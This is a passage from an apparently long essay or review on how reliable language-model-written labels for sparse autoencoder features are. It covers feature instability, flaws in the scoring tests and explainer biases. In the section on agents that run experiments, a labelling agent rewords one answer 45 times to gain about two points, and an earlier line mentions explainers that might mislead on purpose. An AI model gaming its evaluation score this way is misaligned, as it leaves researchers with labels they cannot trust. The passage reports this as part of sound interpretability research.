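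This split revealed a real distinction, but others are arbitrary. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that seemed to activate on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Interpretability researchers call this absorption. A person could sensibly label the first feature "words beginning with 'sta'" and still be wrong about "state". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent.

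Bricken and colleagues suggest that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find, and that smaller dictionaries group similar features together. If so, the exact number of features matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary summarizes the model. A person could read their 512-feature dictionary in about 43 hours.

But an SAE with fewer features leaves more out. With 4,096 features, the SAE's reconstruction preserves 79% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions, and with 131,072 it preserves 94.5%, although the sparsity setting also affects this figure. At five minutes per feature, the reading time rises from about two months to five and a half years, for one layer of a tiny model. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active features per token, a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction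 error. So researchers can choose a small number of features, but they lose more accuracy by doing so in a larger model.

Reconstruction error can't determine the right dictionary size, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

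Disagreement between dictionaries of the same size is harder to explain as a difference in level of detail. Two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features just because they started from different random numbers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred between two runs on Llama 3 8B. In its own experiments on ten models, between 44% and 68% recurred. A feature counts as recurring if the other dictionary contains one that points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

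Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the features a model depends on most were less stable than others. They removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's predictions got worse. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run, while about 27 would be expected for 50 features chosen at random.

They trace most of this to a handful of extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variation along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other out in other directions. Each run finds a different combination. These features are about 1% of the dictionary, but they dominate the ranking because when one is removed, the others no longer cancel out.

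When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. The problem also disappeared in SAEs that penalise large feature strengths, but remained in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Anthropic used the first design and OpenAI used the second for GPT-4, though Delisle and Tan tested neither company's SAEs. The share of all features that recurred, however, stayed between 44% and 68%. At those rates, retraining the SAE on an unchanged model would leave between about a third and just over half of the features without an earlier label.

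At five minutes per feature, a small team could read a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer in a few months. A whole model would take much longer. The smallest set in *Qwen-Scope*, for a model with 2 billion parameters, would take about 33 person-years, and a set a tenth that size would still take more than three. Supporters of automation can therefore reply that people couldn't read any useful dictionary for a whole model, but this doesn't rule out reading one for a single layer.

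It also leaves part of the objection unanswered. If a second run would produce a different list of features, the labels fully describe only one dictionary. (1) assumes that understanding the model requires that particular description, which isn't obvious. A language model can write the labels for far less money than people can, but they would still describe only one dictionary. Some results depend less on the choice of dictionary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* examines how Gemma 3 27B's features respond to changes in a text's script, wording, language and meaning. The pattern was nearly identical with 16,000 features per layer and with 262,000, so using the larger dictionary for that question would have meant labeling sixteen times as many features to get almost the same answer.

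## How accurate automated labels are

Automated labels are useful only if they are accurate, which is premise (5). GPT-4's first labels for GPT-2 XL mostly scored poorly. Typical scores now look respectable, but what they measure depends on the test.

### Four alternatives to simulation

In simulation, a language model predicts from a unit's label how strongly the unit activates on every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues argue that this suits SAE features badly because each feature is inactive on almost all tokens. They instead treat the label as a classifier, testing whether a scorer can use it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

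A label used as a classifier can be too broad or too narrow. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every case where the feature activates, but low precision because it also covers many where the feature doesn't. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

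In detection, the scorer reads a label and several whole passages, then picks the passages that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues typically use 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't activate it. A label can score well on this test without identifying the right token. In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens instead, so labels that identify tokens score well even if they are vague about context.

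One feature in Gemma 2 9B activates on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...". Its label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the label, but the label didn't help it pick out whole passages, because so much English text contains such verbs. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature for simulation, but only had to identify the marked text as part of an address for fuzzing.

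Both tests usually pick their silent passages at random, so they are poor at catching labels that are too broad. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so a scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" would classify nearly all of them correctly even if the label were too broad. EleutherAI also checked its fuzzing scorer by hand and found that it "utterly fails" to reject passages with the wrong tokens marked. It suspected the task was too hard for the model.

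Generation works in the opposite direction. A language model writes ten sentences that fit the label, and researchers run them through the subject model to count how many activate the feature. The label "the word 'stop'" would probably do badly, since many of the sentences would contain neither "don't" nor "won't". The narrow label could score ten out of ten even though it misses every "won't". When EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for a GPT-2 SAE, a significant fraction failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. It is unclear from the post whether the labels or the model writing the sentences caused the failures.

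Intervention scoring ignores what activates a feature and tests what the feature does to the output. Researchers amplify the feature while the subject model continues a prompt. They then measure whether the resulting text makes the label more probable to a second model than ordinary text does:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the label, $i$ is text written with the feature amplified, and $g$ is text written without the change. If the scorer gave the label "reputation" a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 4% after amplified text, the score would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Extreme amplification can make a model repeat the same words whatever the prompt, and such repetition is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, which they measure by how far the intervention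 shifts the model's predictions.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher on this test than random directions did, and their own labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look unexplainable from the text that activates them have a clear effect on the output. Scores were small in the early layers, probably because those layers are further from the output.

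These tests agree only partly. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, while detection had 0.44. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. But the raters judged how well a label fitted the passage they were shown, which is a poor check on whether it also fits many passages where the feature is inactive.

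### Larger explainers and human explainers

Paulo and colleagues compared labels from three language models with labels written by people. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

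Going from Llama 8B to Llama 70B improved the labels, but switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely improved them further. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. All three models date from 2024, so the result doesn't rule out better labels from newer models.

The choice of scorer affects the measured score as much as the choice of explainer. When the researchers kept the labels fixed and replaced the 70-billion-parameter scorer with the 8-billion one, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. It fell by the same amount when they used the smaller model to write the labels. A median of 0.76 is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and a quarter of the labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.67.

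The comparison with people appears to reverse a result from a year earlier, when Bills and colleagues found that people's labels beat GPT-4's. Atkinson and Feucht, summarizing that earlier study, add that scores rose only slowly with the size of the explainer and that even the best simulators fell short of human performance.

Claude's labels had caught up with human labels on fuzzing and detection, but human labels were still ahead on simulation, the test Bills and colleagues used. The middle half of the human labels scored between 0.32 and 0.39 on simulation, against 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude's. The human sample covered only 100 features, and EleutherAI's earlier comparison covered 35, all labelled by one researcher. EleutherAI also warns that people don't write labels to maximise these scores, and that the labels people prefer might need different tests. A tie on one of these tests means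 that a model's label scores about as well as a person's, which can also be wrong.

### Testing the best labels on new sentences

Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring labels from the GPT-2 XL run, drawing 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron fires on text its label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% to be valid. To find what the label misses, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers them.

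On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The labels therefore carry information about their neurons, but they are far less accurate than one would expect from a simulation score of 0.8.

The test counts any activation above zero as firing, but GPT-4 wrote its labels from the strongest activations. Some of the 50% of activations that the labels missed may therefore be weak ones that the labels were not meant to describe. The low threshold also makes it easier for a neuron to count as firing on the words its label covers, yet neurons still failed to fire on more than a third of those words.

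Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts in the simulation test will expose the mistake. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that labels for SAE features scored significantly lower on random text alone, although these labels still beat those for the alternatives tested.

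The causal test checks whether the model uses a neuron as its label implies. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers run the model on the same prompt with the year 2000, record the neuron's value, and insert that value when the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which make up 27% of all labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they selected a share of a layer's neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of the relevant label, and by how closely the neuron's activation tracked the relevant tokens in the test text.

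Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than choosing neurons by the correlation between their activations and tokens. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so part of the failure comes from using single neurons as the unit of analysis. But the correlation method worked on the same neurons, so the labels missed information that a simple statistic could find. This result also bears on premise (4), because the statistic requires a concept chosen in advance but no AI-written labels.

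### Labels for a model with random weights

If labels describe what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should get worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights:

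- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average size and spread of the original weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the model, left in place.

They also included a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so the same word got a different vector each time. They trained SAEs on each version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 random features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

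In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So the test lost its ability to distinguish trained models from randomised ones as the models grew, which is a problem for a method meant for large models.

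The examples help explain the result. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature activates on "trainers", whether the word refers to coaches, shoes or training simulators. In a randomised version, a feature activates on "small", and its label begins "Adjectives describing size". Random layers transform every word in a meaningless way, but they transform the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for it. The control removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may preserve or strengthen sparse structure already present in the text, but they leave open which effect matters more.

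A label like "the word 'small'" would be accurate for such a feature, and a high score for it would be correct. But an average of such scores is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Paulo and colleagues had run a different control, an SAE with random weights applied to a trained model, and its labels scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. The two results suggest that the score depends heavily on whether the SAE was trained and much less on whether the language model was.

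Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, and some features that responded to many different words still had accurate labels. Features in the randomised models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers claim that average label scores can't show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

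### Scoring the same feature twice

A useful score should also stay roughly the same when somebody repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this with about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random draw of passages from it, the model that wrote the label (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), or the label's wording. For comparison, they also changed the SAE's design, which researchers often use these scores to evaluate.

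They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If true differences between features contribute a variance of 0.01 and repeating the test contributes 0.03, the result is 0.25. The study treats anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the study's estimates for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores agree no better than chance.

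| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection give similar scores when a label is reworded, as they should, but different scores when different passages are drawn from the same text. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. The largest share that the design accounted for on any test was 11%, and on that test the choice of text accounted for 50%.

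Some of the effect of changing the text may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But that can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict.

Fuzzing performed poorly in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, although it agreed best with human raters in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The studies used different models, prompts and scorers, so the conflict may come from how each team implemented the test. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer and one layer per model, and they don't claim that their figures hold more widely. They also measured only whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct.

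Averages were much steadier than scores for individual features. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four bodies of text. Sampling error can produce this difference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, tests each neuron's label on 20 passages and reports an average accuracy of 0.866 for 100 neurons of a model designed to be interpretable. With 20 passages, the measured accuracy of a neuron at that level has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Averaging over 100 neurons reduces this error to less than one point.

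So a score can support a claim about a large group of labels while being weak evidence about any one of them. This is awkward for a pipeline that labels millions of features. Paulo and colleagues expect to filter out bad labels by their scores, but a filter based on one draw of passages may keep different features depending on the draw. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting how closely the results agree, which multiplies the amount of scoring by the number of draws.

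### What 95% means for a rare unit

Most of these tests use a much higher proportion of activating passages than ordinary text contains. In *Sparse Transformer*, half of the 20 passages activate the neuron. Paulo and colleagues also use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, although they say that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical SAE feature.

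Suppose a unit fires on 1 passage in 10,000. Its label catches 95% of the passages on which the unit fires, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, the scorer gets 95 right in each group, for an accuracy of 95%. In a million ordinary passages, the same label gives these results:

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flags the passage | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
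| Label doesn't flag it | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged passages (about 0.2%) activate the unit, compared with 95% on the balanced test. The label is equally good in both cases, but silent passages are 9,999 times as common as activating ones in ordinary text, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Researchers can see when a unit fires without a label, by reading its activation directly. The label should tell a reader what the unit responds to, but in this example it covers about 500 times as many passages as the unit responds to. A reader might think the unit detects any request to stop something, when it actually detects one unusual phrase.

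A higher score on the same kind of test wouldn't settle how accurate the label is. If the label flagged none of the 100 silent passages, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and then only about 0.3% of flagged passages would be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 silent passages with no false alarms. Even then, roughly half of the flagged passages could be wrong. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama, checking 30,000 passages per feature would cost about $176,000 for 100,000 features, or $59 million for the largest Claude dictionary.

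*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds similar problems in many of the measures researchers use. It brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and applies two sanity checks, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. Mixing top-activating and random passages fails these checks, as do recall alone and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. Heap and colleagues used AUC for fuzzing, and van der Ben and colleagues used it for fuzzing and detection. AUC doesn't change with how rarely the unit activates, so it can't reveal the problem in the table.

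Some ways of looking for broad labels take less work than reading 30,000 random passages. Generation and the test Huang and colleagues used both check whether the unit fires on text the label covers, so they reveal false alarms quickly. Another approach tests a label on passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels were not specific enough to distinguish such features.

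A high balanced score is still good evidence that a label is broadly about the right subject, because a random label scores about 50%. The score is therefore useful for choosing features to study, if it stays high on a second sample of passages. It is much weaker evidence that a unit responds only to what its label describes, and no evidence that the model uses the unit for that purpose. Ruling out a hidden mechanism requires both claims to be true, so for that use premise (5) requires precision and causal tests that most published scores don't include.

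## Whether labels inherit the weaknesses of the model that writes them

A label may be inaccurate only because the explainer wasn't capable enough, and a newer model might write a better one. But some errors could come from the way automated labelling works, and a newer model might repeat them. The explainer receives a biased sample, mostly the passages on which a unit is most active. It can describe a unit only with concepts it already has words for. If a similar model scores the label, it may share the explainer's mistake and miss the error. Kim and colleagues also mention the risk that an explainer might mislead on purpose.

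### A coffee feature that fires on "coffin"

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels by OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff".

The model uses the coffee feature in the same way. The researchers gave it a sentence about a funeral that broke off after "five people lowered the". The model normally went on to write "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. They also found a "Morocco" feature that fires on other words containing "mor", and a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences that also fires on a photographer's exposure settings. A different coffee feature, in layer 18, behaved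 as its label suggests, even in German and Japanese.

Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the features or the labels are at fault. In the coffee case, the short label "words containing 'coff'" would have been accurate, so the label is at least partly at fault. The error probably comes from the evidence used to write the label, since most text that contains "coff" is about coffee.

Suppose that 2% of the passages that activate such a feature mention coffins, and that the explainer reads 40 activating passages chosen at random. There is a 45% chance that none of them mentions a coffin. The label "coffee" would still match 98% of activating passages. If it matched no non-activating passages, it would be 99% accurate on a balanced test. The label's omission of coffins could therefore go undetected even if the explainer and the scorer both worked perfectly.

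Choosing the strongest activations instead of a random sample can make this worse. In a report on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weaker activations make up over 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones. Some pipelines now sample from the whole range, which helps with weak activations but not with rare ones.

### What a feature fails to fire on

Activating passages also can't show what a feature misses. If every passage that activates a feature contains a harmful request, "harmful requests" looks like a good label, even if the feature fails to activate on half of all harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to the text that activates it.

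They measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that do so most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten similar passages. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, the usual test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the text they should have fired on. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

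Bad test passages could have produced the same result, so the researchers ran a blind comparison. Human raters judged 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature and called 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples. They said the same of 83% of the passages that did activate the feature.

Since the test involves no label, a low score comes from the feature itself, and a better explainer can't raise it. An explainer could at most find the gaps and mention them. But existing labels have problems too. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini the automated label for each feature, and the new passages then activated the features less often. They think this is because some labels are too general and imprecise.

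Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The trend appeared in all seven SAE designs tested. The larger dictionaries, which most need automated labels, therefore have less reliable features. The averages cover only fairly common features that still fire on shortened passages. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, and nobody knows how the excluded features would score.

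### Features that make more sense from the output side

A label based on activating text may also miss how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and financial competition and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

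They tried two ways of giving the explainer evidence about the output. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ by $W_U$, the matrix with which the model turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model itself applies before this multiplication. The result $\mathbf{w}$ has one number per token, and the explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most.

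To test a label against the output, the researchers had the model write text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the text that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini picked the right text for 49% of the ordinary labels and 56.5% of those from the output method that needs less compute.

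Ordinary labels did better on a test of what activates the feature, but combining the evidence gave the best results on both tests. Adding either kind of output evidence to the activating passages raised the success rate on the activation test from about 57% to 67%. The explainer was the same model in these cases, so the improvement came entirely from the evidence it was given.

The method can also label some dead features, because even a dead feature has a direction. The usual pipeline has to skip these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia lists as dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one seemed to promote or suppress. They activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the model's other layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only one ordinary token. At least some features therefore look dead only because the text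 researchers used didn't activate them.

### Is the explainer or the feature at fault?

Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to answer this. It shows a researcher the passages that activate a feature, along with labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and three scores for each label. If the researcher decides that the labels don't fit, they look for a pattern that all the explainers missed. Finding one means that the explainers failed. If the passages have nothing in common, that suggests the SAE failed to learn a coherent feature.

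The table gives the results for the three experts who used it on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Explainers missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Concept split arbitrarily between two features | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

If these figures are right, a perfect explainer would fix fewer than one label in ten, and most of the remaining failures would need a better SAE. But classifiers assigned nearly all of the categories, and their assignments matched the later careful review poorly. The experts' manual judgements support the same conclusion less strongly. They found no coherent pattern 61 times and blamed the explainers 20 times, with each feature counted once for every expert who judged it. Features best described by their output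 can also look like noise in DECODE, and Kim and colleagues accept that such features may deserve a separate category.

Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at the same question on a smaller scale and put more of the blame on the labels. They checked 50 labels for features of Gemma 2 2B, all written by Claude Haiku 4.5 using Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. Nineteen failed:

- seven were too broad or too narrow;
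- seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the next token;
- three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word label that a person replaced with 14 words;
- two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

They had no category for a feature without a coherent pattern, so they counted every failure as a failure of the label. Their sample also came from a different model. Still, the two studies show how much the diagnosis depends on the researchers' starting categories. Neither study had correct labels to compare with.

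### Concepts without words

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. This is the hardest part of the objection to test. Parkhamchuk and Payne could say that the label "short substrings" was wrong because a person had noticed the final "u" and could describe it, and the same is true of "coff". Every documented failure of this kind involves a concept someone could name, because otherwise nobody would have known the label was wrong.

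A feature that tracks something unfamiliar would probably look like noise. DECODE's experts read 20 passages per feature, and an expert who sees no pattern can't tell whether the passages lack one or have one that people don't recognise. Some of the features in which the experts found no coherent pattern may have an unrecognised one, but the study gives no way to estimate how many.

Evidence from the output has a narrower version of the same limit. Because this evidence consists of tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect it to work badly for features that no token expresses, such as those that track a word's position in the text.

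Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid the explainer's vocabulary by not using an explainer. They work directly from the weights of the model and the SAE, without running any text through them. One calculation finds the input tokens most likely to switch a feature on, and another finds the output tokens that it promotes:

$$\boldsymbol{l}_E = \mathbf{w}_{\text{enc}} W_E^{T}, \qquad \boldsymbol{l}_U = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{dec}})\, W_U$$

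Here $\mathbf{w}_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the SAE uses to detect the feature, and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it uses to write the feature back. $W_E$ holds the model's vector for each input token, and FinalNorm is the same kind of rescaling as before. A feature passes the test if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top tokens.

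About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed the output-side test. That share depends on thresholds the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how many features are meaningful. Interventions supported the predictions. The researchers removed 100 passing features per layer and compared each with a similar feature that had failed the test. In 88% to 100% of these pairs, removing the passing feature had the larger effect on the predicted token's score.

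Liu and Deng point out that a feature can have a precise function without matching any token, such as changing which earlier words the next layer attends to. They can calculate this effect from the weights, but the result is a list of numbers for each part of that layer, which someone still has to put into words. Their method avoids the biases of sampled text and of explainers, but it does not solve the vocabulary problem for features that fail the token test.

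### When the explainer and the scorer agree

The model that writes the labels often scores them too. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write labels and to judge them against the output. In DECODE, Llama scored its own labels as well as those of the other two models. Kim and colleagues call this "a self-referential validation loop", in which errors may go unnoticed.

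The objection is weaker for detection and fuzzing, because they check the scorer's predictions against the feature's real activations, not against either model's judgment. Shared mistakes can still go undetected in two ways. The test passages may not include the case that both models miss, like the coffins. Or both models may interpret a vague label the same way, so that the scorer predicts well from it but a human reader is misled.

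DECODE offers some evidence that bad labels can score well. For comparison with the experts, Kim and colleagues assigned every category using automated measures alone. This procedure classified as well explained 58% of the features that their careful review had classed as having no coherent pattern.

Using several explainers doesn't guarantee a correct label, because they can be wrong together. For one feature, the explainers agreed on "careful examination of records". An expert who couldn't see a pattern in the passages took this label as a hypothesis, checked the passages again and rejected it after finding several mismatches. Another expert usually read the shared labels before the passages, and later changed three "needs revision" judgements to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute those changes to the influence of the labels, and recommend that people read the passages first.

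Even their reference answers weren't fully independent, because the researcher who did the careful review consulted Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning for each feature. They describe these answers as the researcher's interpretation, not ground truth.

### Agents that run experiments

An agent can look for evidence that the standard pipeline doesn't provide. If it is testing whether a feature is about coffee, it can write sentences about coffins and check whether they also activate the feature. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for image models. It finds the images that activate a unit, generates and edits new ones to test its hypotheses, and writes a description. Rott Shaham and colleagues found its descriptions comparable to those of human experts.

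Some of the same researchers had earlier built FIND, a benchmark of functions written by people, so the correct descriptions are known. An agent can't see inside a function and has to work out what it does by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. Agents based on language models often got the general behaviour right but missed details, such as an exception in one part of the function's range. The coffee label has the same kind of fault. However, FIND can't test for concepts without words, because somebody had to describe each function to write it.

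Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to label SAE features and designed its tools to address the failures they had found in the 50 labels. The agent could sample weaker activations, write sentences to disprove its hypothesis, amplify a feature to see its effect on the output, and score its own drafts. They compared it on 27 features with the standard Delphi pipeline and with human interpretability researchers. The researchers could also test their own prompts and amplify features. The embedding test measures how close a label's meaning is to that of the passages.

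| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experiments didn't raise the scores, but they did improve some individual labels. For example, the standard pipeline labeled one feature as firing on the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it fires on television-related nouns.

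The low human scores are harder to interpret. For one feature, the standard label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels are more accurate, and that the scorer does badly with labels that include exceptions and rare cases. But they wrote the criteria for a good label, and the humans wrote their labels to meet those criteria. None of the 27 features has a correct answer to check against, so we can't tell from the data whether the humans or the scorer got it wrong.

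The agent's behaviour supports their suspicion about the scores. It rarely amplified features, because doing so taught it nothing that improved detection or fuzzing. On one feature it tested four theories, then reworded its answer 45 times to gain about two percentage points. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like those of the standard pipeline. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the label with the highest score beat both. A more capable agent trained on the same scores would presumably also get better at raising them.

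Using agents also removes much of automation's price advantage. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, labelling the 33.6 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost between $13 million and $57 million. That is still less than human labelling would cost, but far more than the several thousand dollars for a single-pass pipeline.

### Explainers trained for the job

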